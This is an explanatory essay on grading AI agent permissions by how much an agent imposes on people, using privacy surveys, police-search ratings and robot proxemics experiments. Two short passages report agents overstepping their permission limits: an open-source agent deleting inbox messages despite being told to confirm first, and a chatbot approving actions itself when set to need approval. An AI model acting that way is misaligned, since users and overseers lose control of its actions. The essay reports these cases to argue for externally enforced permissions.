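# Grading AI agent permissions by how much the agent imposes on people

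## What does it mean to grade an agent's permissions by how much it imposes on people?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, through tools or a body, as well as produce text. Its permissions are the rules for which actions it may take. Designers mostly write these rules in technical terms, such as which files, tools and web domains the agent may use. They could instead grade each action by how much it imposes on the people it affects. Gathering data about someone would be at the mild end of the scale, moving someone's body would be at the severe end, and an agent would be allowed to act up to some point in between.

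An imaginary robot in a care home can record a resident with its camera and microphones, wait beside her chair, urge her to take a tablet, or hold her arm to stop a fall. Researchers have built several of its parts. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot for managing medication in dementia care. A dozen healthy adults tried two versions of it, one that only spoke and one that also gestured and moved about. In a demonstration from *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), a person slumps back onto a sofa, and a robot approaches and stays nearby.

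An agent's act imposes on a person when it intrudes on their privacy, space, free choice or bodily integrity. The care-home robot's four acts illustrate four proposed levels of imposition: data collection, presence, nudging and physical action. A nudge shifts behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing incentives much. Software agents can impose too. An email assistant can read what a colleague wrote in confidence, interrupt a call with a pop-up (about the closest it comes to presence), and put its owner's favourite supplier at the top of a list. If it controls a smart lock, it can also shut someone in.

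Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses independence, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own tools. This difference hardly matters for grading imposition; what enforces the permission matters more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. An instruction like hers leaves the decision with the agent. A permission in the stricter sense is a rule enforced, wherever possible, by something outside the agent's judgement, such as a proxy that blocks the delete command or a motor controller that limits grip strength.

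A bystander is someone an agent affects who neither deployed it nor agreed to deal with it. In the care home, that includes a visiting daughter, the woman in the next bed, and arguably the resident herself if nobody obtained her consent. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) worried particularly about informed consent from psychiatric patients. Bystanders also have difficulty protecting themselves around a machine that moves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) notes that the limits of what such a machine can sense move with it and are harder to anticipate than a stationary device's.

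### Force, harm, risk and autonomy

It is easy to mix imposition up with four neighbouring ideas, and each would produce a different scale.

If the scale measured physical force, three of the four levels would be at zero, because a camera exerts no force on the person it films, and neither does a robot that stands by a chair or talks about tablets. Force may seem like the natural measure because the phrase "force continuum" comes from policing, where departments rank kinds of force by severity.

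Imposition also differs from harm, because an imposition can do its target good. Holding a resident to stop a fall is the most physical thing the robot does and quite possibly what the resident is most grateful for. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* generally spoke well of robots that help people move, and one saw "not really many ethical issues" in them. People can also react to the same behaviour in opposite ways. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compared two systems that differed only in intervention strategy. Some participants found the frequent interventions overbearing and felt less competent because of them. Others agreed that the system that intervened more often was more intrusive, but preferred it as company in an unfamiliar place.

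Public-health ethicists have already debated a similar scale. The ladder in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats* (2022) ranks what a state can do by intrusiveness, from doing nothing at the bottom to removing choice altogether at the top. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that such a ladder treats every intervention as a loss of autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which interventions can also increase autonomy. This is a good objection to any scale on which "higher" means "worse", but it is weaker if "higher" only means "needs more justification", which is the more charitable reading of a permission scale.

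Whether an act imposes on someone who asked for it depends on how one defines privacy. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the idea of privacy as being let alone with definitions based on control, under which a person who willingly lets others in has lost nothing. On a control-based view, the resident who asks for the robot's arm loses no privacy, but the resident who waved it away does. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) already tests whether a robot stops its approach and drops the offer once a person declines help. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every stakeholder group except the residents wanted the robot to try motivating a resident who refused therapy before it accepted her refusal, though all of them agreed that her decision should be final.

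Risk is usually calculated as the probability of damage multiplied by its size, but an agent can impose on people even when everything goes right. If the robot films the resident washing, it has fully imposed on the resident even if nobody ever leaks the footage. Risk and imposition can differ widely under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which scores agents on factors including autonomy, the authority to act, how widely damage would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The framework places physical agents, including industrial automation, in its high-risk tier, although a welding arm behind a fence imposes on nobody. The Nuffield Council likewise asks decision-makers to weigh intrusiveness separately from the degree of harm and the certainty of the evidence.

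Autonomy level is how much an agent decides without a person, whatever it is deciding on, so it differs from how much the agent imposes on people. If a nurse presses a button to make a robot hold someone's arm, the robot has almost no autonomy, but the hold is as much of an imposition as if the robot had decided on it. A robot that chooses when to recharge has autonomy but imposes on no one. Several frameworks also separate autonomy from related properties. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines it independently of permission, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates it from capability. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation treats the limits on what the coding agent Codex may do separately from the policy on when it must ask.

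*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) grades care robotics systems by how far their decisions lead to action, from A0 (passive sensing) to A3 (bounded care action). This scale is easy to mistake for a measure of how much a system imposes on people. A thermometer and a bedroom camera that only relay data would both get an A0, though few patients would find them equally intrusive.

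### Kinds of order

A ranking can be strong or weak, and "scale" covers several sorts.

In a total order, for any two items *a* and *b*, either *a* ranks at or below *b* or *b* ranks at or below *a*. Teachers use one to decide how much help to give a child learning a skill. The VCU Autism Center's hierarchy of prompts starts with no prompt, followed by visual, gestural and spoken prompts, modelling (showing the child what to do), partial physical prompting and full physical prompting. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Using the System of Least to Most Prompts* gives much the same sequence, from a hint such as "What's next?" to hand-under-hand guidance.

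A partial order leaves some pairs of permissions unranked. OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation explains that a Codex profile combines rules about files with separate rules about network access. One profile might let the agent edit files but not go online, while another might let it go online but only read files. Each allows something the other forbids, so neither ranks higher.

A continuum is a total order whose items also share a unit, so the distances between them can be compared. The robot's driving speed is a continuum because the step from 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second is the same size as the step from 0.4 to 0.6. The VCU Autism Center also calls its prompt hierarchy a continuum, but it isn't one in this strict sense, because there is no unit for measuring the distance between a spoken prompt and a guided hand.

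A scale is cumulative when each level permits everything the levels below it permit. In Codex, for example, "write" access to a folder includes "read" access. If Pₙ is the set of acts that level n permits, a cumulative scale with four levels requires P₁ ⊂ P₂ ⊂ P₃ ⊂ P₄.

Someone who proposes to treat force as a continuum may therefore be claiming that the levels have a ranking, that they share a unit, and that a higher permission includes the lower ones. One of these claims may hold where another fails, and a permission system would use them for different purposes. A rule such as "use the least imposing act that will work" needs only the ranking. It does not require the robot to try each level in turn. In *Intervention ladder informs Lords behaviour change report*, the director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that one "cannot always start at the bottom", and advice would come too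 late for a resident who is already falling. A budget needs the shared unit, because someone has to know the exchange rate between words and touch before the robot can trade ten reminders for one steadying hand.

An agent that needs a high level of permission doesn't always need the lower levels too. A powered walking frame, for example, may need permission to grip and steady its user, but not to film her or press her about her tablets. If each level included all those below it, a manager could specify a robot's permissions just by writing "level 4" on its licence.

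### Where the four levels come from

The order (data collection, presence, nudging, physical action) combines ideas from privacy research, public health, policing and teaching. It is not an established standard, and no published framework appears to use it.

The kinds of imposition come mostly from privacy research. Rueben and colleagues divide the privacy that robots can disturb into informational, physical, psychological and social branches, without ranking them by severity. Physical privacy covers personal space and territory, psychological privacy covers thoughts and values, and social privacy includes influence from other people, so three of the four levels can be traced to this scheme. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, applied the same four branches to home robots after interviewing 19 people in the United States. They classed both a robot entering a room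 uninvited and a robot touching someone to take a temperature as matters of physical privacy. The four-level order instead separates those two acts and places nudging between them.

Other lists are similar and don't rank their items either. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) says users should control what an agent may "sense, infer, share, recommend, and execute". In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025) sort the risks of AI with a body into physical, informational, economic and social ones.

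The ranking is borrowed from public health, policing and teaching. Nuffield's ladder puts active monitoring one rung above doing nothing, and the council has called nudging a fairly low rung that still needs justification. Police continua, such as the one in the National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009), put an officer's presence below speech and speech below touch, and the teachers' hierarchies also put speech below touch. Together, these sources rank monitoring below nudging, and presence below speech below touch. They don't rank recording someone against standing next to her, because the public-health ladder has no rung for presence and the police continuum has none for data. The result is only a partial order, and anyone who puts data collection at the bottom has added that step. Nuffield's ladder is also disputed, and *Snakes and ladders* argues that it is not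 a useful model for policy decisions and is likely to produce poor ones.

### The appeal of a single scale

The main reason to use a single scale is that it is simpler for people to work with. Four kinds of imposition, each switched on or off, allow 2⁴ = 16 settings. A cumulative scale leaves five, which permit either nothing or everything up to level 1, 2, 3 or 4. A manager can explain five settings to a family in a few minutes and choose one with a single dial, and an inspector can audit the choice by searching the robot's logs for any act above the chosen level. The drawback is that the other eleven settings are no longer available, including the walking frame's.

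The drawback may be worth accepting, since complicated permissions fail in practice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and noted that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Twelve of the 21 proposals try to spare users the work of specifying rules. The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to hand decisions to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. When a permission was set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. An inspector could learn little about the agent's behavior from a setting like that, even though the label is simple.

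Still, rules that are easy to set don't necessarily protect people. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They faced 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people asked about every action, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 at the prompt.

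Yan's categories are unranked, so the experiment does not directly test a single scale. It does suggest that a simple set of categories can rest on finer distinctions. The four categories draw on three separate labels: what an action does, how sensitive the data are, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's own environment. Reading a bank record, for example, is a mild action that involves sensitive data. Codex similarly has three built-in profiles, ranging from read-only to full access, and separate file and network rules for tasks that fit none of them.

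## Is collecting data the mildest thing an agent can do to someone?

The proposed scale understandably puts data collection at the bottom. A camera doesn't touch the person it films, block her way or interrupt what she is doing. Other schemes for describing agents make a similar assumption. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, for example, gives an agent that can only observe a score of zero for its effect on the world.

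But a few mild examples of data collection aren't enough to support the scale. Placing data collection at level 1 and physical contact at level 4 implies that every act of data collection imposes less than every act of physical contact. Reading a resident's diary would then have to be milder than taking her elbow. One well-supported counterexample would show that the ranking is wrong.

Some of the best evidence on such pairs comes from American research on police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have often asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society would accept as reasonable. Judges usually answer from legal principle, but researchers can also survey people about which expectations they accept as reasonable.

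### Ratings of police searches

Slobogin and Schumacher (1993), in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, asked 217 people to rate the intrusiveness of 50 kinds of search and seizure from 0 to 100. They took most of the scenarios from court cases. Some participants read about searches of their own property and others about searches of somebody else's. Within each of these groups, some learned what evidence the police were looking for and others did not. Seven of the average ratings were:

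| What the police did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Patted someone down | 54.76 |
| Arrested someone and held them for 48 hours | 65.58 |
| Read someone's bank records | 71.60 |
| Had surgery performed on someone's shoulder | 74.17 |
| Read someone's diary | 85.56 |
| Monitored someone's phone for 30 days | 87.67 |
| Searched a body cavity | 90.14 |

Reading bank records scored 17 points higher than a pat-down, though it involves no physical contact. Monitoring a phone for a month scored within three points of a body cavity search. Going through rubbish in opaque bags scored far lower, at 45.0, and inspecting the outside of a car in public scored 19.5. Scores for data collection therefore ranged from under 20 to almost 88, most of the scale, and overlapped with those for physical contact for much of that range. Slobogin's proportionality principle, which ties the justification police need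 to how intrusive a search is, is compatible with this overlap because, unlike the four-level order, it doesn't require all searches of one kind to rank together.

The figure for arrest is odd, since few people would choose two days in a cell over letting a detective see their bank statements. Slobogin and Schumacher also considered it an anomaly. Participants may have assumed that the person arrested had done something to deserve it.

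Ratings also varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 24.8 for bank records and 33.2 for ten minutes of questioning on a pavement. With 217 raters, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap between two averages. But if the pat-down ratings were about as spread out as those for bank records, and both sets were roughly bell-shaped, one random person's rating of a pat-down would be higher than another's rating of a bank search about a third of the time. A permission scale built on the averages would get the order wrong for many of the people an agent meets.

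Slobogin and Schumacher expected people to find a search less intrusive when they knew its purpose, and reported finding this. But naming the evidence lowered the ratings for some searches and raised them for others, and the statistical test compared all four groups at once, which is a poor way to isolate the effect of purpose. When other researchers put the scenarios to 159 students some years later, naming a purpose lowered the average rating for 43 of 51 scenarios, but only ten of those drops were statistically significant. The students found a helicopter flight over a back garden significantly more intrusive when they knew the reason for it.

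Slobogin and Schumacher suggested that a search's purpose matters to raters because they may assume the target is guilty, fear the crime under investigation, or accept a search that is meant to protect them. They thought only the last reason fitted the values behind the Fourth Amendment, since the law is supposed to take the position of an innocent person.

The care-home robot's operator could describe the same footage as "it films your room" or "it films your room in case you fall." Most people would probably rate the second as less intrusive, so the operator could make the filming sound milder without filming any less. A stated purpose deserves more weight if something outside the agent enforces it, for example by deleting all footage that doesn't show a fall.

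The same students also judged how similar pairs of scenarios were, and mapping their answers well took three dimensions. In two of the three groups that weren't told the purpose of the search, the researchers interpreted the dimensions as whether the police were searching a person or property, what they did (looking, rummaging or touching), and how intrusive it was. When students knew the purpose, the seriousness of the crime became one of the dimensions. So people can place searches on a single scale when a questionnaire asks them to, but they don't seem to think of them that way otherwise.

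### What later surveys found

Jacobi and Jaeger (2024), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, asked 118 American adults, recruited online and with an average age of 42, to rate 15 of the 1993 scenarios. The new ratings correlated strongly with the old ones (r = .77, where 1 would be a perfect match). After three decades of the internet, the average for bank records had risen from 71.6 to 86.4 and the average for a diary from 85.6 to 91.3. The only significant fall was for ten minutes of questioning on a pavement, from 69.5 to 46.4. None of the 15 scenarios involves an officer touching anyone, so the survey supports the high ratings for data but does not retest the comparison with touch.

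Jacobi and Jaeger added five scenarios with newer technology, some of them closer to what an agent might do. Hiding an electronic bug on someone's office desk received an average rating of 89.0. Flying a drone with a camera 400 yards above a back garden averaged 80.6, compared with 66.8 for watching someone in a garden through binoculars. The newer methods scored higher as a group than the older ones, but smart glasses that identify a person by facial recognition averaged only 60.9, a little above a dog sniffing someone's body.

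The ratings had no significant correlation with how the Supreme Court had treated the same methods. Jacobi and Jaeger argue that judges are likely to confuse society's expectations with their own. Engineers who rank an agent's actions by intuition could easily make the same mistake.

*The Perceived Intrusiveness of Searching Electronic Devices at the Border* (Kugler, 2014) makes the most direct comparison between searches of data and searches of the body. In a survey of about 300 American adults, respondents rated searches of phones, laptops and tablets as about as intrusive as strip searches and body cavity searches. They also rated device searches as the most revealing of sensitive information, and only slightly less embarrassing than the most intimate body searches. Most believed that border officers needed cause to search a device, although officers had historically been free to search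 all of a traveller's possessions. Device searches may therefore feel intrusive partly because people don't expect them.

In *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood examine how often lawyers and judges cite 13 empirical studies, including Kugler's, from the three decades up to the end of 2023. They found only 33 citations in briefs and 13 in judicial opinions, against at least 546 in scholarly work. They also report that researchers in this field, despite their different questions and methods, all find that the public expects more privacy than courts usually recognise. This strong agreement concerns the gap between the public and the courts, so it is weak evidence about whether people find data collection more intrusive than touch. The review also doesn't combine the studies' ratings into one estimate. Kugler's comparison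 is therefore better evidence for the order of the four levels than the agreement among all 13 studies.

### Why data can weigh so much

A resident knows when a robot takes her arm, and she can pull away or shout for a nurse. If it records her telling a friend that she is afraid of her son, she may never find out, so she has no chance to refuse. The high rating for the hidden bug fits this explanation, as does the 84.0 that Jacobi and Jaeger's participants gave to using someone's secretary as an undercover agent. Both scenarios also expose what people say at work, though, so we can't tell how much of either rating is due to secrecy. Software agents can be even harder to notice. A colleague who writes to you in confidence gets no sign that your email assistant has also read the message.

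A recording can also last for decades and be copied in the meantime, whereas a robot's hold on someone ends when it lets go, though an injury may last. After an agent handles one email, the text may remain in the model's working context, a memory file, the logs of a tool it called and somebody's backup. Deleting one copy leaves the rest, and the sender has no practical way to check. This weakens any safeguard that relies on undoing a mistake, because an administrator can restore a file that an agent deleted but can't make a stranger forget a diary. No one can be sure today what people will later be able to learn from a recording. For example, a video of someone walking across a room might one day be enough to diagnose an illness.

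Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when combined, which is called aggregation. A robot in a care home with 64 residents might note yes-or-no facts about an unnamed resident, such as whether she gets up before seven. If each fact is true of half the residents and the facts are independent of one another, the first leaves 32 candidates and the second leaves 16. Six facts are enough to identify her, because 2⁶ = 64. Real facts don't divide people this neatly, but the number of candidates can still shrink very quickly.

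Combining facts can reveal new things about a person as well as identify her. A night-time trip to the bathroom, an unfinished meal or a question asked twice means little alone. From a month of all three, an insurer might infer that she is becoming ill before she has told her family. Collecting several facts can therefore impose more on her than the sum of what each would impose alone. A permission system that checks each act separately would approve every observation and miss what they reveal together. American lawyers have a similar idea, the mosaic theory, under which many individually lawful observations can together amount to a search.

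Aggregation probably explains much of Kugler's result. A phone holds years of its owner's messages, photographs and search history in one place, so one search of the phone exposes all of them. A month of phone monitoring builds up a similar collection. An AI agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment history can combine all three in minutes and draw conclusions from them, including some its user never asked for.

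### Judging data by its setting

If the same kind of act can score 20 or 88, "data collection" is too broad a category to have one place on a scale. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to divide it. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from. A description of a flow includes whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but a doctor who gives the same information to the patient's employer breaks the norms of medicine.

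Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin tested part of this idea in *Measuring Privacy*. Earlier surveys had asked people how "sensitive" various kinds of information were. Martin and Nissenbaum instead gave 569 people short scenarios that systematically varied who received the data and how the recipient used it, and asked how well each scenario met their privacy expectations. How much the type of information mattered depended heavily on the recipient and the use, so a list of fixed scores, such as 9 for medical data and 3 for shopping data, leaves out much of what people are judging.

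When the robot's camera films a resident on the floor of her room, the collection is the same whoever receives the picture, but the effect on her depends on the recipient. Sending it to the nurse on duty is part of the care the home exists to provide. Sending it to the resident's daughter may be welcome or mortifying, depending on what the resident has agreed to. Sending it to the manufacturer to train the next model serves a purpose outside her care, and sending it to an insurer could cost her money.

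The email assistant is a harder case. Suppose a colleague writes to you about her divorce, trusting you to keep it private. If the assistant summarises the message for you and stores nothing, one could argue that the information still reaches only the person she intended. If the assistant later uses the message to explain to your manager why a project is late, it breaks her confidence. Both uses rely on the same permission to read email, so a rule that covers only reading can't distinguish them.

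People also disagree about whether the assistant, or the company running it, counts as a recipient. Someone who thinks privacy is about what other people learn will see little imposition in a program reading a message that no other human sees, while someone who thinks it is about control will object that the colleague who sent the message never chose this reader. In *The Privacy Paradox II*, Wittes and Kohse examine the possibility that people care more about hiding things from parents, neighbours and friends than from distant companies. A person buying contraceptives online gives up some privacy to the shop but gains some from the people around her. By that reasoning, a household robot that chats to the family could be worse than a cloud service that knows more. This may not hold for everyone, particularly people with reason to fear a company or a government.

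Contextual integrity is hard to apply to some agents because it relies on norms, and new settings may not have any yet. There is no shared understanding, for example, of what a robot in the bedroom may remember. Existing norms can also be bad, such as a custom of telling relatives everything about an elderly person without asking her. Nissenbaum's answer is to also ask whose interests a flow of information serves and whether it supports the setting's purpose. That seems right, but it calls for judgement, and two sensible people could disagree about how it applies to the fallen resident's daughter. The theory is more useful for working out what a permission has to specify than for giving it a number.

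### From police searches to AI agents

All the ratings above concern the police, who can use what they find to put people in prison. People may dislike bank searches partly because they fear prosecution, and a care robot has no such power. The original participants were also few and mostly students, and they were imagining searches they had probably never experienced. The word "intrusive" may also have raised the ratings for privacy violations, since it fits reading a diary more naturally than a painful grip. Asking which act people would pay most to avoid might produce a different order.

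It is also not always clear what people mean by an expectation. *Types of Privacy Expectations* (2020) distinguishes several kinds and reports that people hold them separately, based on responses from 1,249 US internet users who considered a bank collecting their data. Someone can predict that a robot will record her and still think it should not. Expectations can also be influenced. In a second experiment, Jacobi and Jaeger told participants what share of society believed people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in information held by new technologies. Participants expected more privacy when the share was 51% or 89% than when it was 23%, with no detectable difference between the two higher figures. A company that told its users "most people are comfortable with this" might therefore shift the ratings it later cited.

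These are good reasons not to copy the numbers. Students in the early 1990s were judging detectives, so their answers don't justify giving an agent's access to bank records a score of 72 and its steadying someone by hand a 55. The order of items with close scores is also unlikely to carry over, since a pat-down by a machine might well feel worse than one by a trained officer.

The objection gives much less support to the rule that data collection always ranks below physical contact. Kugler's participants, who were adults from outside the original student samples, also ranked a search of data alongside the most invasive searches of the body. The likely reasons for those ratings don't depend on the searcher being a police officer, since an agent can also watch in secret, keep copies and combine what it learns. The police scenarios may even understate how much data collection and physical contact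 overlap in intrusiveness. They come from court cases, so they include the kinds of touching people go to court over and leave out the hand under the elbow that a resident asks for on the stairs. Most people would surely accept that help from a robot more readily than they would let it read their diary.

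## How close may a robot come before its presence is an imposition?

Presence is the second level of the proposed scale. It looks much easier to grade than data collection because a robot's distance from a person can be measured, while there is no unit for how private a diary is. Distance is also continuous, so a permission could be as short as "stay at least one metre away", though choosing the number is hard.

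The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall founded proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, in the 1960s. He described four zones around a person, which *A Review on Human–Robot Proxemics* lists with their uses. Intimate distance, up to 46 cm, is for embracing, touching and whispering. Personal distance, from 46 to 122 cm, is for good friends and family. Social distance, from 1.2 to 3.7 metres, is for acquaintances, and public distance, beyond that, is for giving a speech. Hall also split each zone into a close and a far phase. The far phase of personal distance begins at 76 cm.

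Roboticists have often borrowed these zones, but Hall was describing how people in places such as northern Europe behave with each other. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) point out in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* that the edge of the intimate zone is in a different place when a robot approaches instead of a person. The zones also correspond to kinds of relationship, and a robot doesn't fit any of them well. A care-home robot, for example, has to enter a resident's intimate zone to steady them on the stairs, even though the two have no intimate relationship.

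### Stopping an approaching robot

Researchers can directly measure the right distance for a robot. In a stopping-distance experiment, a robot starts a few metres away and moves towards a volunteer, who halts it when it has come close enough. The researchers record the remaining gap, change something about the robot or the room, and repeat the trial.

In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) used this method to test whether a robot's posture matters. Their 41 volunteers, mostly from a university and 25 years old on average, sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight at them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 metres per second, well below walking pace. They pressed a mouse button when the robot reached the closest distance they found comfortable. Each volunteer did this with the robot's arms in four different postures and in two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide, with the eight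 combinations in random order.

| Arm posture | Forward reach | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Limit that covers 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Fully extended | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

With its arms fully extended, the robot had to stop 31 to 36 cm further away on average than with its arms down. Part of this increase comes from how Gao and colleagues measured distance. They measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and the outstretched hands are 45 cm closer to the chair than the robot's chest is. Since the average rose by less than 45 cm, volunteers typically let the hands come nearer than they had let the chest.

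The more cautious volunteers seem to have reacted differently. The limit that covers 80% of people rose by 59 cm, which is more than the full reach of the arms. So some people may have been responding to what the robot looked able to do, as well as to how close its nearest part was. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

The width of the room affected how people felt, but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot. Of the 41 volunteers, 36 said the robot's closeness made them feel more constrained in the narrow room. Comfort ratings were slightly lower there and pupils were wider, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. Room width might still affect what people do in practice, because the volunteers could only press a button, whereas in a real corridor they might have stepped back or turned sideways.

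### Turning stopping distances into a limit

To turn these measurements into a rule, someone has to choose the share q of people who should not feel the need to stop the robot. If D is the stopping distance of a randomly chosen person, the limit L is the q-quantile of D, the distance for which P(D ≤ L) = q.

Suppose that ten care-home residents stop a robot at 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 75, 85, 100, 120 and 160 cm (invented numbers). To set a limit that suits 80% of residents, the formula that Gao and colleagues used gives position 1 + 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 8.2 in the ordered list. That is a fifth of the way from the eighth value to the ninth, or 104 cm. A robot that stops at 104 cm is far enough away for eight residents and too close for two. The limit would be 72.5 cm for 50% of residents and 124 cm for 90%.

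The average of the ten distances is 81.5 cm, which would be a poor limit because four of the residents would have stopped the robot before it came that close. Likewise, in the real data, volunteers stopped the robot at 98 cm on average when its arms were fully extended, but it would have to stay 147 cm away to satisfy 80% of them.

An experiment can't determine whether 80% is the right share. A robot that kept to this limit and approached fifty people a day would come too close to about ten of them. The method also doesn't account for how much more distance those people want. If the most cautious resident had stopped the robot at 300 cm instead of 160 cm, the limit would still be 104 cm. A resident who is frightened of the robot one day will probably be frightened the next, so the robot could impose on the same two people every day. Letting residents set a larger distance for themselves would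 help them more than raising the limit for everyone.

Gao and colleagues also calculated how much closer a robot could come by changing its posture. Under the 80% rule, a robot with its arms fully extended must stop at 1.47 metres. If it lowers its arms there, it can continue to 1.10 metres. The model predicts that 7.8% of people would stop it at that distance, compared with 35.8% if its arms were still extended. These figures are calculated from the stopping distances, and nobody has yet tested how people react when a robot lowers its arms in front of them. Still, they are a strong reason for permissions to specify posture as well as distance.

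### Speed, eyes and elbows

A gap of one metre is also less comfortable if the robot is moving fast. Jafari and colleagues had 32 volunteers walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, for half of them and at 2.8 metres per second for the other half. Each person met it five times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The average was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose sharply as the smallest gap between person and robot increased to about half a metre, then levelled off.

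Comfort was most closely related to the projected time to collision, which is how long the robot and the person would take to meet if neither changed course or speed. A gap of 1.2 metres leaves three seconds if the robot approaches a seated person at 0.4 metres per second, but less than a third of a second if the robot is moving at 2.8 metres per second and the person is walking towards it at 1.4.

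The evidence on sideways distance is mixed. Comfort seemed to peak when the robot passed 0.75 to 1 metre to the side, but this pattern could easily be due to chance. An earlier, more tightly controlled experiment found that comfort kept rising with distance.

None of these measures is a good guide to how a particular person will feel. Jafari and colleagues combined six of them to predict whether someone was comfortable, and the prediction was right in 96 of 145 encounters. Always guessing "comfortable" would have been right in 95. The researchers also tested the predictor on the data they had used to build it, which usually makes a predictor look more accurate than it is.

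A robot might do better by watching how each person reacts. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people wore eye-tracking glasses while they chatted with Ameca, a humanoid 187 cm tall, for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort fell only from 8.3 out of 10 at two metres to 7.6 at half a metre, with no significant difference between any two distances. Everyone started at two metres and moved closer, so people may have been getting used to Ameca along the way. Ameca also stood still, and people may well mind a robot walking up to them more than one standing half a metre away.

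The best program for judging comfort from the eye data scored 0.73 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. It was right about 67% of the time, while the published scores imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right about 64% of the time. Its most useful input was pupil size, which is an ambiguous signal. In Gao and colleagues' wide room, people's pupils opened wider for the robot with its arms down, the posture they found most comfortable, than for the robot with its arms fully extended. A robot that used such a program would also impose on people in another way, by recording data about their eyes to judge whether it was standing too close.

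Even for one person, the acceptable distance depends on the part of the body. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 18 people with a backpack carrying two robot arms, which a hidden operator moved. Seventeen wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from their head and face. Most would let the arms come within about a palm's width of their torso if the approach was brief and had a clear purpose. They wanted about a fist's width around the elbow, where a knock makes people flinch. Fifteen accepted near-contact or a brief touch on the hands and forearms when the task called for it.

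So most wearers minded a robot hand near their face, even if it didn't touch them, more than one that brushed against their forearm. This is a problem for any scale that ranks all contact above all presence. The distances wearers wanted also changed with the situation. One wearer normally wanted the robot arms away from their chest, but was happy for one to come closer when both their hands were full and they needed a tool.

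Control made a difference too. In one part of the experiment the arms followed a standard script, and in another they followed rules the wearers had written. Wearers' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose less when the arms approached under the wearers' own rules. They also gave the arms a median safety rating of 3.33 under their own rules, compared with 3.00 under the script. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people care about having a say in how close a robot comes, which a fixed distance doesn't account for.

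### Discomfort without a press of the button

Gao and colleagues distinguish between physical safety, discomfort and the decision to intervene. The distance a robot needs to avoid hitting someone depends on its speed, brakes and sensors, and industrial standards already cover it. A robot can keep that distance and still make people uncomfortable, and people can be uncomfortable without stopping it.

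In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, nobody pressed the stop button within reach, but several wearers said afterwards that some approaches near the face had felt "too close" or "a bit scary". They put up with these approaches because they didn't think the arm was out of control. An inspector who judged the arms by how often people stopped them would have missed this discomfort.

When people press the button probably also depends on what they think it is for. Gao and colleagues told their volunteers to press it as soon as the robot reached the edge of their comfort. A care-home resident might think a red button is for emergencies and let the robot come much closer before pressing it. Laboratory stopping distances are therefore a reasonable starting point for a limit, but how often residents press stop is a poor guide to whether the limit is working.

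A robot's software can treat the three thresholds differently. Gao and colleagues suggest making physical safety a limit the robot may never cross, setting a maximum for the predicted chance that someone will intervene, and trying to keep discomfort low when choosing a route. A single distance scale would merge all three into one number.

### Bystanders on the pavement

Laboratory volunteers have agreed to meet a robot and can usually stop it. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has not agreed to the encounter and can keep a distance only by moving.

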